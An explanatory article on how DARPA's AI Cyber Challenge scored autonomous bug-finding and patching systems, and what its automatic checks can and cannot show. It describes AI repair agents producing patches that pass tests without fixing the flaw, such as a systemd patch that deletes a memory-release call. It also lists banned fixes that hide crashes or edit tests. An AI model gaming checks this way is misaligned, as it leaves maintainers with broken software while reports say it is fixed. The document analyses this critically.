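# Oracle design in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and what its results test

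## The competition and the claim about checkable tasks

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition that ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Teams built autonomous computer systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the competition with its health counterpart, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). DARPA calls these entries cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), and the rules barred people from helping a CRS while it worked. Software also did most of the scoring. It ran submitted inputs to check whether they caused a crash, and it applied submitted repairs and ran tests on the result.

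AIxCC is of interest outside computer security because of how it scored entries. Some AI researchers hold that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the sooner AI will master it. AIxCC looks like an example, but whether it is one depends a good deal on what the checks accepted and who chose the tasks.

### From the announcement to the semifinal

DARPA (2023) announced the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. The agency argued that software runs everything from financial systems to public utilities, and that defenders lack tools to secure it at that scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to provide their technology to competitors, and the Open Source Security Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, served as an adviser. ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and enlarged the prize pool, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025),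 a podcast episode about the results.

AIxCC had a precedent in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which autonomous systems attacked and defended custom-made programs on a special operating system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of AIxCC so far, points to two main differences: AIxCC used the source code of real open-source projects, and it gave competitors large language models, which the earlier teams did not have. The study draws on the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Some of its authors were involved in the competition, including Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organizers.

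DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set prizes totaling $29.5 million. Up to seven small businesses could win $1 million each for a written concept, before they had shown a working system. The top seven teams in the semifinal would get $2 million each, and the top three in the final would share $8.5 million. In return, finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software, which all seven did.

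The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference also in Las Vegas. Every CRS faced the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the text-extraction tool Apache Tika. Zhang and colleagues count 42 competing teams, while DARPA (2024) reported "nearly 40" systems. Seven teams advanced to the final. The semifinal's budgets were hundreds of times smaller than the final's, according to *Two-year Recap* by the blogger lkmidas (2025), a core member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. That team's CRS achieved nothing on one or two of the five projects because it hit errors while building the software that nobody had tested for.

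### The final

The final began with three unscored exhibition rounds between April and June 2025. The one scored round opened on 26 June and lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for commercial language models. Nothing that a CRS submitted after exhausting either budget counted towards its score, under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

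The organizers enforced autonomy by revoking the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when a round opened. From then on, a CRS could reach little beyond the competition's server, the approved language models and whatever it needed to build the software under test. If it broke down on the second day, nobody could restart it. The team of lkmidas chose simple, stable components over newer research ideas because it feared such a breakdown.

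The scored round had 53 challenges. Five earned no points, which left 48, drawn from 24 projects in C and Java. The smallest project, the image-metadata library libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has about 4.9 million. Sixteen of the 48 were full-scan challenges, in which a CRS had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the codebase. The other 32 were delta-scan challenges, in which the CRS received a specific change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Zhang and colleagues explain that full scans imitate a new release and delta scans imitate a proposed edit, both routine events in software development.

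For each challenge, a CRS could submit an input that demonstrates a flaw, a patch that removes one, or both. It could also label alerts from static-analysis tools (which inspect code without running it) as correct or incorrect, and group its findings that concerned the same flaw.

### The seven finalists

DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, Trail of Bits the second of $3 million, and Theori the third of $1.5 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 and patched 43 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted.

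| Place | Team | CRS | Background | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Universities and industry | Many independent bug-finding modules and eight different repair agents |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Industry | Fixed workflows, with language models only where older tools fall short |
| 3 | Theori | RoboDuck | Industry | Language-model agents that work through lists of suspected bugs |
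| 4 | all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | FuzzingBrain | Academic | A simple structure with 23 separate language-model strategies |
| 5 | Shellphish | Artiphishell | Academic | 53 components, the widest coverage of techniques |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Academic | Mostly conventional bug-finding, with language models in a supporting role |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Industry | A central task distributor for conventional tools and several language models |

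All seven finalists combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that uses no language model, and differed mainly in how much of the work they gave to each. Conventional tools could have achieved part of what the finalists did, which matters for any lesson drawn about AI.

### Oracles, harnesses and crashes

An oracle, in software testing, is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right. A person can serve as one, by reading a patch and approving it, for example. In AIxCC the oracle was mostly automatic, and it relied on tools that programmers already used to test their own code. A small example shows how these fit together. It is a simplified C version of a test program from Pigweed, an open-source collection of software for embedded devices:

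```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdio.h>

/* The function under test */
void check_tag(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (len < 3) return;
    if (buf[0] != 'F') return;
    if (buf[1] != 'U') return;
    if (buf[2] != 'Z') return;
    if (buf[len] == 'Z')          /* one byte too far */
        puts("tag found");
}

/* The harness */
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
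    check_tag(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A buffer is a block of memory that holds a fixed number of bytes. This one holds `len` bytes, at positions 0 to `len` − 1, so `buf[len]` is the byte just after the end. C doesn't prevent such a read. In an ordinary build, the function reads whatever is there and usually continues without an error. In real software, the same mistake can leak a password or encryption key stored next to the buffer.

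The second function is the harness, a small program that feeds chosen input bytes into one part of the software under test. Large programs need many harnesses. LLVM, the compiler project that develops the widely used fuzzing tool libFuzzer, recommends a separate one for each data format. Wireshark, which decodes many network protocols, came with 47. For the final, the organizers took their build tools and harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

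A sanitizer is instrumentation that the compiler adds to a program, "making incorrect behavior generate errors at runtime", in the words of LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation. When a defined kind of error occurs, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the error. AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors, places forbidden zones around each buffer and checks every read and write against them. If someone builds the example with AddressSanitizer and feeds it the three bytes `FUZ`, the function reads `buf[3]`, which is in a forbidden zone, and the program halts. The report gives the type of error and the address in memory. A sample report published by Android begins "AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow".

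Someone or something still has to find `FUZ`. Fuzzing does this by running the program on many generated inputs until one crashes it. Three random bytes have about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right, but modern fuzzers do better than chance. They record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new part, and change it further. An input that starts with `F` passes the first comparison, so the fuzzer keeps it and goes on to vary the second byte.

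The input `FUZ` is then a proof of vulnerability (PoV), and anyone can reproduce the crash by running it through the same harness. The check is quick and doesn't require knowing what the tag is for, because the oracle relies only on the sanitizer detecting a read outside the buffer.

A CRS could find two kinds of flaw in this way. A planted vulnerability is one that the organizers added to a challenge along with their own PoV, so they knew in advance that an input could trigger it. The organizers kept these flaws out of the public versions of the software (DARPA, 2025). A zero-day, as AIxCC used the term, is a flaw that was already in the real software, unknown to its maintainers. Zero-days also earned points if a CRS could produce the crash, and eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw.

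Sources disagree about where the planted flaws came from. Just after the scored round opened, Trail of Bits wrote in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) that the flaws were often historic vulnerabilities that the organizers had put back. If so, a language model's training data might have included descriptions of them and their fixes. Zhang and colleagues report that most were new flaws, written by hand and only inspired by historic ones, to avoid this problem. Their account is better informed because they had the organizers' records.

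### Verifier's law

The best-known wording of the claim that AIxCC might support is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei starts from the observation that solving a task and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does any good would take years. Preparation can also make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. The organizers of AIxCC did this kind of preparation on a large scale when they assembled the harnesses, the tests and the planted flaws.

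From this Wei derives "verifier's law", which has two parts. The first concerns training: how easy it is to teach AI a task is, in Wei's words, "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The second is a prediction that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The reasoning runs through reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to a reward. Rewards require a check, so for Wei being able to verify solutions amounts to being able to build a training environment. According to the essay, the ability to train AI on a task depends on five properties:

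1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the outcome of the check corresponds as closely as possible to the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse, beyond a plain pass or fail.

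The toy example does well on the first three. It lacks the fifth because it is a pass-or-fail check. Most AI benchmarks lack it too, and Wei notes that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score. The fourth is harder to be confident about, especially for patches, because a patch can stop a crash and still be a bad repair.

Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025, calling verifiability the "most predictive feature" for forecasting which work AI will automate. Here, "verifiability thesis" means the claim, common to both arguments, that how easily a task's answers can be checked predicts how soon AI masters it.

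AIxCC fits this thesis, since automatic checks did most of the scoring and the systems did well. In support of the thesis, Wei writes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. Wei also writes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, then a long list of solved benchmarks is little evidence of how AI does on such tasks.

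Something similar may be true of AIxCC. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), a draft of the semifinal's scoring, lists automated evaluation as its first objective, reasoning that because the competition was automated, "scoring must also be automated". DARPA also wanted to reward patches that human maintainers would be likely to accept, but conceded that this is difficult to measure objectively. As a stand-in, the draft used linters, programs that flag poor coding style, and a clean result raised a patch's score by 5 per cent. Judgements that a machine could not make thus had little weight from the start. Success in AIxCC could be evidence that AI masters checkable tasks first, or it could simply reflect DARPA's decision to set tasks that a machine can mark.

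## How a crash became a proof of vulnerability

In AIxCC's final, a CRS earned points for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that crashed the software. An accurate description alone earned nothing.

The sample problem in the 2023 draft rules shows why a crash is useful evidence. DARPA chose a published flaw in a part of the Linux kernel that passes messages between computers in a cluster. The faulty code reserves memory based on one length field in an incoming message, then copies the number of bytes given in another. An attacker who states a small size for the memory and a large one for the copy can write past the end of the reserved block. A simple query in CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, flags this flaw as one of 60 suspicious places in the kernel, and someone then has to work out which of them are real. An input that crashes the kernel proves that the flaw it triggers is real.

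### One PoV from submission to verdict

Suppose a CRS is analysing shadowsocks-libev, an internet proxy with about 19,000 lines of C. It finds that a short piece of malformed JSON (a text format for structured data) makes the program read past the end of a buffer. Under DARPA's guide to the final, the CRS would send the organizers' server six pieces of information.

| Field | In this example | Purpose |
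|---|---|---|
| Challenge identifier | The shadowsocks challenge | Selects the code to build |
| Harness name | The project's only harness | Selects the part of the program that receives the input |
| Sanitizer | AddressSanitizer | Selects the kind of error to detect |
| Engine | libFuzzer | Runs the harness; no other engine was allowed |
| Architecture | x86_64 | States the processor type; no other type was allowed |
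| Input | The malformed JSON | Supplies the bytes that should cause the crash |

The server first checked only that the message was complete and well formed, and immediately returned a tracking number. The organizers' software then verified the submission by building the harness with the chosen sanitizer, running the submitted bytes through it and recording whether the program crashed. The CRS could request the result during the round. A PoV that failed to reproduce its crash scored nothing and lowered the team's accuracy.

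Little about this check was secret, since the teams had the same build-and-run tools before the final. A CRS could test an input as often as its budget allowed and submit only what worked. Few jobs outside programming let the worker run the final check thousands of times in advance at almost no cost.

In delta-scan challenges, the crash also had to be impossible before the code change. DARPA gives the example of an older flaw in disabled code, which counts if the change enables that code by altering a setting.

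The organizers could re-examine a PoV after the round, including by hand. The 2023 draft demanded automated scoring, but DARPA softened this demand within months. Its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) asks for scoring that is "primarily automated, with manual review as needed".

### A list of flaws drawn up afterwards

For the final, DARPA defined a vulnerability as one that "enables a harness-reachable crash". The harness requirement and the crash requirement each exclude flaws that a security engineer would want to know about. A flaw in code that no harness reaches could not score, even if an attacker could reach it by another route. Zhang and colleagues explain that five of the final's 53 challenges earned no points because the organizers had not supplied harnesses for them. DARPA treated work on such challenges as optional research.

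DARPA settled the list of flaws after the round, using every team's PoVs and its own PoVs and patches, in what it called an "inductive process". The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, but they could not know in advance which zero-days the software contained or what inputs the competitors would find. In practice, they counted a group of inputs that seemed to trigger the same fault as one flaw.

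The results show what share of the 63 planted flaws the systems found, but not what share of the zero-days, because nobody knows how many zero-days the systems missed.

### From a named sanitizer to any crash

DARPA had originally asked more of a CRS than a crash.

| | Draft, December 2023 | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the flaw | Expected sanitizer, harness and faulty lines of code | Expected sanitizer and the code change that introduced the flaw | None beyond the harness and build settings |
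| Accepted proof | The named sanitizer detects an error | The named sanitizer detects an error | Any reproducible crash |
| Eligible types of flaw | A set list, within the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous | A list supplied to competitors | Any type that causes a crash in C or Java code |

DARPA called the extra information "proof of understanding". A CRS was supposed to know what kind of flaw it had found, not just that the program had crashed. This was probably a weak test of understanding. A CRS that had run a standard sanitizer on its own input could copy the sanitizer's name from the crash report. To identify the code change, it could replay the input against successive versions of the project until it reached the first one that crashed, which takes computing time but no understanding of the flaw. DARPA planned to examine the faulty lines of code without scoring them,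 and the semifinal rules no longer asked for them.

The requirement could also penalize correct answers. *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*, a January 2024 blog post by Trail of Bits, illustrates the problem with the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. The catalogue has separate entries for writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer and out-of-bounds operations in general, and a single flaw can fit all three. If DARPA had built a separate sanitizer for each entry, a CRS could have proved a real flaw but lost the points for naming the wrong sanitizer. Trail of Bits recommended sanitizers that each covered a broader class of flaws.

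The semifinal's sanitizers were fairly coarse. DARPA based them on existing tools, including AddressSanitizer, which covers all three of those entries, and similar tools for the Linux kernel. A CRS still had to name the right sanitizer and identify the right code change. The second task was well defined because the organizers had planted at most one flaw in each change.

For the final, DARPA dropped both demands. The choice of sanitizer became a build setting, and a crash counted even if no sanitizer had caused it. According to lkmidas, this included libFuzzer stopping a program for running too long or using too much memory. The organizers also planted such flaws. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library that handles PDF files, led to four that caused timeouts and two that exhausted memory.

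The new rule made it less likely that a CRS would lose points for a real discovery, but it also meant that a PoV proved less. Writing outside a buffer may let an attacker take control of a program, while a timeout only shows that some input keeps the program busy. Whether an input causes a timeout also depends partly on the chosen limit. A program that needs 40 seconds to process a file fails if the limit is 30 seconds and passes if it is 60.

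### What the sanitizers detect and what they miss

Besides the small overrun in the earlier `FUZ` example, AddressSanitizer detects when a program uses memory after releasing it or releases the same memory twice. Forty of the 63 planted flaws were in C, and most of those were memory errors. But AddressSanitizer misses a memory error when the faulty access jumps over a forbidden zone and lands inside another buffer. It also doesn't detect a program reading memory that it has reserved but never filled, which a separate tool, MemorySanitizer, is designed to detect.

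UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer covers operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or exceeding the largest value a signed integer can hold. Adding 1 to the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647, usually produces −2,147,483,648, and the program continues with the wrong number. AddressSanitizer reports no error at that point because the program hasn't accessed memory outside a buffer. The wrong number may cause damage later, for instance if the program uses it to decide how much memory to reserve.

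The planted flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, was a signed integer overflow of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that detecting it required UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and that Trail of Bits' Buttercup was the only CRS to handle it. They list it among the flaws that a conventional fuzzer could find under laboratory conditions, so it was not especially difficult. A CRS that tested only with AddressSanitizer could have triggered the overflow and still recorded a normal run.

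Java needs a different approach because it checks array bounds and manages memory automatically, which makes the overflows typical of C rare. The danger lies more in what a program does with its input. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java with its own sanitizers, intercepts risky operations such as starting another program or opening a network connection. To detect command injection, it raises an alarm if the software tries to run a command named `jazze`, a name unlikely to belong to a real command. An input that can insert that name could insert any other command too. The planted Java flaws included command injection and path traversal, in which, for example, a malicious archive writes files outside the folder where it is being unpacked.

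An automatic check can detect some flaws that involve no memory error, as long as someone can state the violation in general terms. "The input should not choose which program to run" is a sound rule for most software. But many security rules are specific to one organization. If a hospital system lets any nurse open any patient's record, whether that is a flaw depends on the hospital's policy. The software fetches and displays the record correctly, and no sanitizer reports an error. Nor would a sanitizer report an error if an online shop accepted an order for minus two shirts and paid the customer a refund.

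CSET, a security and technology research center at Georgetown University, notes that automated techniques struggle with flaws in complex business logic and flaws that depend on many state changes between components. A fuzzer directed by AI can still find only certain types of flaw.

A developer can partly work around this by writing the hospital's policy into the code as an assertion, a line that stops the program when a condition is false. Under the final's rules, the resulting crash would have counted if a harness could reach it. But somebody first has to know the policy and express it precisely, which may be the hardest part of the job.

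AIxCC provides almost no evidence about how well AI finds broken access rules or faulty business logic, because a CRS's ability to find these flaws did not affect its discovery score.

### When two crashes are one flaw

One flaw can produce many crashing inputs. Lacrosse's CRS generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and broke down. The organizers therefore had to decide which PoVs triggered the same flaw, a step called deduplication. DARPA called the PoVs in one group "variant PoVs".

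If the organizers mistakenly split one flaw into two, a CRS could earn points twice for one discovery. If they mistakenly merged two flaws, a CRS that had found both would get credit for only one. Merging could also make a good patch fail, because a patch had to stop the crash from every variant PoV in its group.

DARPA's illustration shows ten PoVs, seven from four CRSs and three from the organizers, that trace back to four flaws. Five of the PoVs demonstrate the same flaw. Another flaw has only one PoV, which came from a CRS rather than the organizers, as would happen with a zero-day that only one team had found.

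One way to group PoVs is by crash signature, which usually combines the type of error with the call stack, the chain of functions that were running when the program stopped. Slides from O2Lab, the research group behind FuzzingBrain, show a signature made of these two parts. The method is fast, but it groups PoVs by symptom rather than by underlying flaw. A program that corrupts its own memory may crash much later and in a different part of the code, so one flaw can produce several signatures. Two separate flaws can also produce the same signature.

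The organizers' own patches can be used to group PoVs by cause. In outline, the organizers apply the patch for one planted flaw and replay the PoVs, and those that no longer cause a crash belong to that flaw. Each patch has to be specific, since a broad one might stop several unrelated crashes. The method also can't be used for zero-days until someone has written a patch. DARPA combined both methods with others and offered its scripts to the teams for review. Even so, lkmidas, writing about 12 hours before the results, was not certain exactly how the organizers had grouped the PoVs.

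In the shadowsocks example, the number of distinct flaws depends on the deduplication method. The malformed JSON from earlier would crash `json_parse_ex`, a function in which Zhang and colleagues count five planted overflows. All five are reads past the end of a buffer, and they differ only in the line where they occur. A signature that includes line numbers separates them into five flaws, while one that identifies the function but not the line groups them as one. Several CRSs used methods of the second kind and failed to tell the five apart, so they risked discarding real discoveries as duplicates. The organizers' documents show that they chose the shadowsocks flaws to test deduplication and patching, and did not intend them to be hard to find.

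A maintainer might well count these five flaws as one mistake made five times, which would give the final 59 planted flaws instead of 63. Three CRSs repaired shadowsocks flaws for which they had no PoV, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the repetition, which let some systems recognize the pattern and fix every instance in one patch. A sanitizer can't determine which count is right, because that depends on what the count is for, so the organizers had to choose.

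The finalists also had trouble grouping crashes. During the second exhibition round, lkmidas's team tried both the organizers' call-stack matching and a language model, and each merged crashes with different causes. The team went back to a cautious grouping by crash location and error type, then compared patches. If the patch for each of two crashes also stopped the other, its CRS treated them as the same flaw. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes a similar solution in the winning system, which skipped a new PoV if an earlier patch already stopped its crash. Team Atlanta had still seen many duplicates after the organizers' filtering, which it thought understandable given the problem's difficulty.

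The call stack is a particularly poor guide to the cause of a timeout, because a program stuck in a loop may be at any point in that loop when time runs out. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the timeout flaws in PDFBox hard to tell apart.

### Where the check was fragile

Replaying the input gave a clear result for most PoVs, but for some, the result depended on details of the procedure that have little to do with whether the flaw is real.

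One of the planted flaws in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers, made the program release the same memory twice. The PoV did not crash the program until the second run. The organizers caught the crash because they ran every input 100 times by default. Some CRSs had access to the same tool but ran each candidate only once, saw no crash and threw away valid PoVs.

A crash can also hide other flaws, because it ends the run. In PDFBox, one planted timeout was so easy to trigger that it kept fuzzers from reaching two memory-exhaustion flaws deeper in the code. A CRS could in principle have repaired the first flaw temporarily and continued searching, but none tried. The check was correct on every input here, but it didn't help in getting past the first flaw.

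The hardest cases to automate involve the harness. DARPA required a PoV to show a problem in the software under test, "not simply a problem in the harness". Suppose the harness in the earlier toy program passed `size + 1` to `check_tag` instead of `size`. Given the two bytes `FU`, the function would treat the input as three bytes long and read past the end. AddressSanitizer would report an error inside `check_tag`, although the mistake is in the harness.

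That case is easy for anyone who reads the code, but others are less clear. A harness might pass a null pointer to a library function whose documentation doesn't cover whether callers may do so. The library has a flaw if callers may do this; otherwise, the harness is wrong. The sanitizer's report is identical either way, so deciding between them means working out what the library's developers intended. DARPA gave no points for a reproducible PoV that exposed only a faulty harness, but did not count it against the team's accuracy.

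A CRS had to make the same distinction when it wrote patches, because DARPA did not accept patches that changed the harness. Team Atlanta's CRS skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, since the harness files in every earlier challenge had fit that pattern. During a last integration test, a few hours before the deadline, the team discovered that this one line of code could have ruined its entry.

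## How patches were judged and what the checks missed

DARPA defined a patch as a change to the source code that removes a vulnerability while preserving what the software is meant to do. A single run of a program can prove that a flaw exists, but it can't prove that a patch meets either condition. The organizers therefore used a series of tests and gave points only to patches that passed all of them.

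### From submission to verdict

A CRS submitted each patch as a unified diff, a standard text format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. It had to name the challenge but not the flaw it was trying to fix. DARPA's guide to the final describes four steps, which the organizers' software carried out in this order:

1. Apply the patch to the challenge's source code. In a delta-scan challenge, the code change went in first.
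2. Build the patched software and the relevant harness.
3. Run all available functional tests.
4. After the challenge deadline, replay the PoVs. A patch fixed a flaw only if it stopped the crash from every variant PoV for that flaw.

The functional tests could include the project's own public tests and tests the organizers wrote for the challenge. Only some challenges gave the CRS a way to run tests. A CRS could still learn something about the hidden tests by asking the server for a submission's status during the round. A patch that built but failed a functional test did not lower the team's accuracy. DARPA reasoned that developers often revise a patch after an automatic test fails, so it allowed a CRS to do the same.

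The replay was much harder to prepare for because it took place after the deadline and used PoVs from every team and the organizers, most of which were new to any given CRS. Before submitting, a CRS could run the whole check on a PoV but only part of the check on a patch.

The ten PoVs in DARPA's illustration of grouping also show how the replay works. They come from four systems, CRS A to CRS D, and from the challenge's authors, whose PoV names begin with "CA".

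| Flaw | PoVs a patch must stop | From the organizers | From the CRSs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuln-1 | Five | CA-1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1 |
| Vuln-2 | Two | CA-2 | A-2 |
| Vuln-3 | Two | CA-3 | D-2 |
| Vuln-4 | One | None | C-1 |

A patch for Vuln-2 must stop the crashes from both A-2 and CA-2. If CRS A writes a patch that stops only the crash from its own input, A-2, the patch does not count as a fix. CRS B never found Vuln-2, but it can still submit a patch for it, and that patch is tested against the same two PoVs.

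The replay was weakest for zero-days that only one team had found. In the example, a patch for Vuln-1 has to survive five PoVs, while a patch for Vuln-4 has to survive only one. If CRS C is the only system to patch Vuln-4, its patch has been tested only against its own PoV.

Competition between the teams may have made the replay stricter. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a blog post from the week of the results, a PoV could defeat a rival's patch and lower that team's accuracy. Trail of Bits built its CRS to test PoVs against existing patches and to submit those that might break other teams' patches. Submitting extra PoVs for a known flaw did not lower a team's own accuracy, so teams had little reason to withhold them. But no CRS had access to another team's patches, so it could not check which inputs would get past them.

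The organizers tested each patch alone, on the original code, so the check did not show whether the patches worked together. A maintainer who received ten patches would want to apply all ten.

### What the semifinal had required

In the semifinal, a CRS could patch only flaws it had found itself. The server issued an identifier for each flaw that a CRS proved, and every patch had to include one. Each patch received a functionality score and a security score, both either 0 or 1, and DARPA multiplied them, so a patch that failed on either measure scored 0. Zhang and colleagues report that tying repair to discovery disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. DARPA corrected this in the final by separating the two tasks and testing patches against everyone's PoVs.

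The semifinal's guide warned that systems that generate patches and test them until one passes are prone to "patch overfitting", in which a patch satisfies the tests without being a general repair. DARPA planned to counter this with good tests, some of them hidden, and with additional analysis tools. The guide also stated that the organizers would not measure new vulnerabilities that a patch introduced. The four steps in the final did not include a search for new flaws either, so a patch that introduced one would fail only if a functional test or an existing PoV happened to trigger it.

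### Choosing which patches counted

One CRS could submit several patches that fixed overlapping sets of flaws, so the organizers had to select the ones that would score. Suppose a CRS submits patch P, which fixes flaws X and Y, then patch Q, which fixes only X, and patch R, which fixes only Y. DARPA's guide gives priority to specific patches, which suggests choosing Q and R. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as the smallest set of patches that covers every repaired flaw, with specificity used to choose between patches for the same flaw. Read literally, that would favour P alone. DARPA referred the teams to its published scripts for the details.

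On either account, the leftover patches counted as inaccurate, even if they were good repairs. When two patches did the same work, the later one scored, so a CRS could replace an early attempt with a better one, though this lowered its accuracy. The number of scoring patches could never exceed the number of flaws repaired. DARPA wanted to stop teams from collecting points by submitting many slightly different versions of one fix.

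The preference for specific patches does not always match what a maintainer would want. For example, a single patch could remove all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, and a maintainer would probably rather review that than five narrow patches. But it would count as only one scoring patch, while the narrow ones could have counted as five.

### Fixes that the rules had to ban

Some patches could pass all four steps and still be useless. For example, a patch could prevent a double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, by deleting every call to `free`, the C function that releases memory. The software would still build, a short test would still pass, and no PoV for the double free would crash it. But the program would never release any memory, so a server that runs for weeks may eventually run out.

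DARPA's rules for both rounds listed this fix as an example of "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide an issue. The rules also prohibited patches that kept a sanitizer from detecting the error, for instance by starting a separate process to isolate the fault. In Java, a patch could not add or change a Security Manager, a component that restricts what a program may do. Patches in any language could not edit the functional tests to pass them.

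Software can enforce some of these bans. A list of changed files shows whether a patch touched the tests or the harness, and a patch that did scored nothing and lowered the team's accuracy. The other bans depend on whether a fix is "unrealistic" or violates "the spirit of the competition", so somebody has to read the patch to decide. DARPA planned further reviews of the patches after the round to assess their quality and integrity.

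The penalty for such fixes was disqualification, which should deter a team from designing a CRS to cheat. It is less suited to a language model that produces one bad patch among many good ones without anyone intending it. In that case, it is useful to know how often bad patches get through, but that can't be determined from the rules.

### Why a pass proves less than a crash

A PoV needs only one input that makes the program fail, but a patch has to work for every input. No input may trigger the flaw any more, and the program must otherwise behave as it should. Tests can show that a patch is wrong but can't prove it correct, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A mathematical proof could cover all of them, but only if someone had first written down exactly what the program is supposed to do.

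Suppose a hospital's software copies each patient's name into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. The buffer has room for 15 letters and the zero byte that ends a string in C. One team's CRS submits a PoV with a 40-letter name, and another team's CRS submits one with 100 letters. The only functional test stores the name "Ada" and reads it back. Four possible patches would fare as follows.

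| Patch | 40-letter PoV | 100-letter PoV | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the buffer to 64 bytes | No crash | Crash | Pass |
| Refuse every name | No crash | No crash | Fail |
| Cut every name to 15 letters | No crash | No crash | Pass |
| Reserve as much memory as the name needs | No crash | No crash | Pass |

The other team's PoV exposes the first patch, and the functional test exposes the second. The last two patches get the same results, although the third makes any two patients whose names share the first 15 letters look like the same person. A test with two such names would reveal the problem, but the original program crashed on long names, so its existing tests are unlikely to include any. Someone who already understood the flaw would have to write that test.

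The way most systems produce patches makes this weakness more serious. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its CRS, describes a repair agent called Vincent that prompts a language model for a patch and then evaluates it. If the patch fails to compile, leaves a crash or breaks a test, the agent reports the failure to the model and tries again. All seven finalists used a similar loop. Because the loop stops when the checks pass, it selects for patches that pass them, and the final patch can still be wrong in ways the checks don't detect.

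### Two reviewers and 110 passing results

Zhang and colleagues measured that difference for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight agents in Team Atlanta's CRS. Both repair agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, and received true PoVs for the 63 planted flaws, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. At least two security experts then checked the patches that had passed every automatic test.

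| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 of 63 (84%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
| Passing results that the reviewers rejected | 20 of 53 (38%) | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Flaws repaired correctly | 33 of 63 (52%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

The study calls the rejected results patches, but the numbers are counts of flaws. Subtracting the rejections leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues list as within each agent's ability. For these agents, a pass meant a correct repair only a little more than half the time. The automatic checks also ranked the two agents in the wrong order. MultiRetrieval led by four flaws before the review and trailed by two after it, though both gaps are small.

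Some of the authors belonged to Team Atlanta, but they reported the higher rejection rate for that team's agent, so there is no sign that the review favoured it.

The rejected patches contained five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | In PDFBox, a patch stopped an infinite loop with a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause in place |
| Incomplete fix | Also in PDFBox, a patch hardened an XML parser against malicious files but omitted a critical security setting |
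| Changed functionality | In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, a patch turned relative links into absolute ones during unpacking |
| New bug | In systemd, a patch for a double free removed a call that releases memory, which created a memory leak |
| Missing domain knowledge | In Wireshark, patches trusted the length that a network packet reports for itself, and confused it with the length that the program had verified |

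The systemd patch passed even though it was a small version of the fix that DARPA had banned. It deleted one call instead of all of them.

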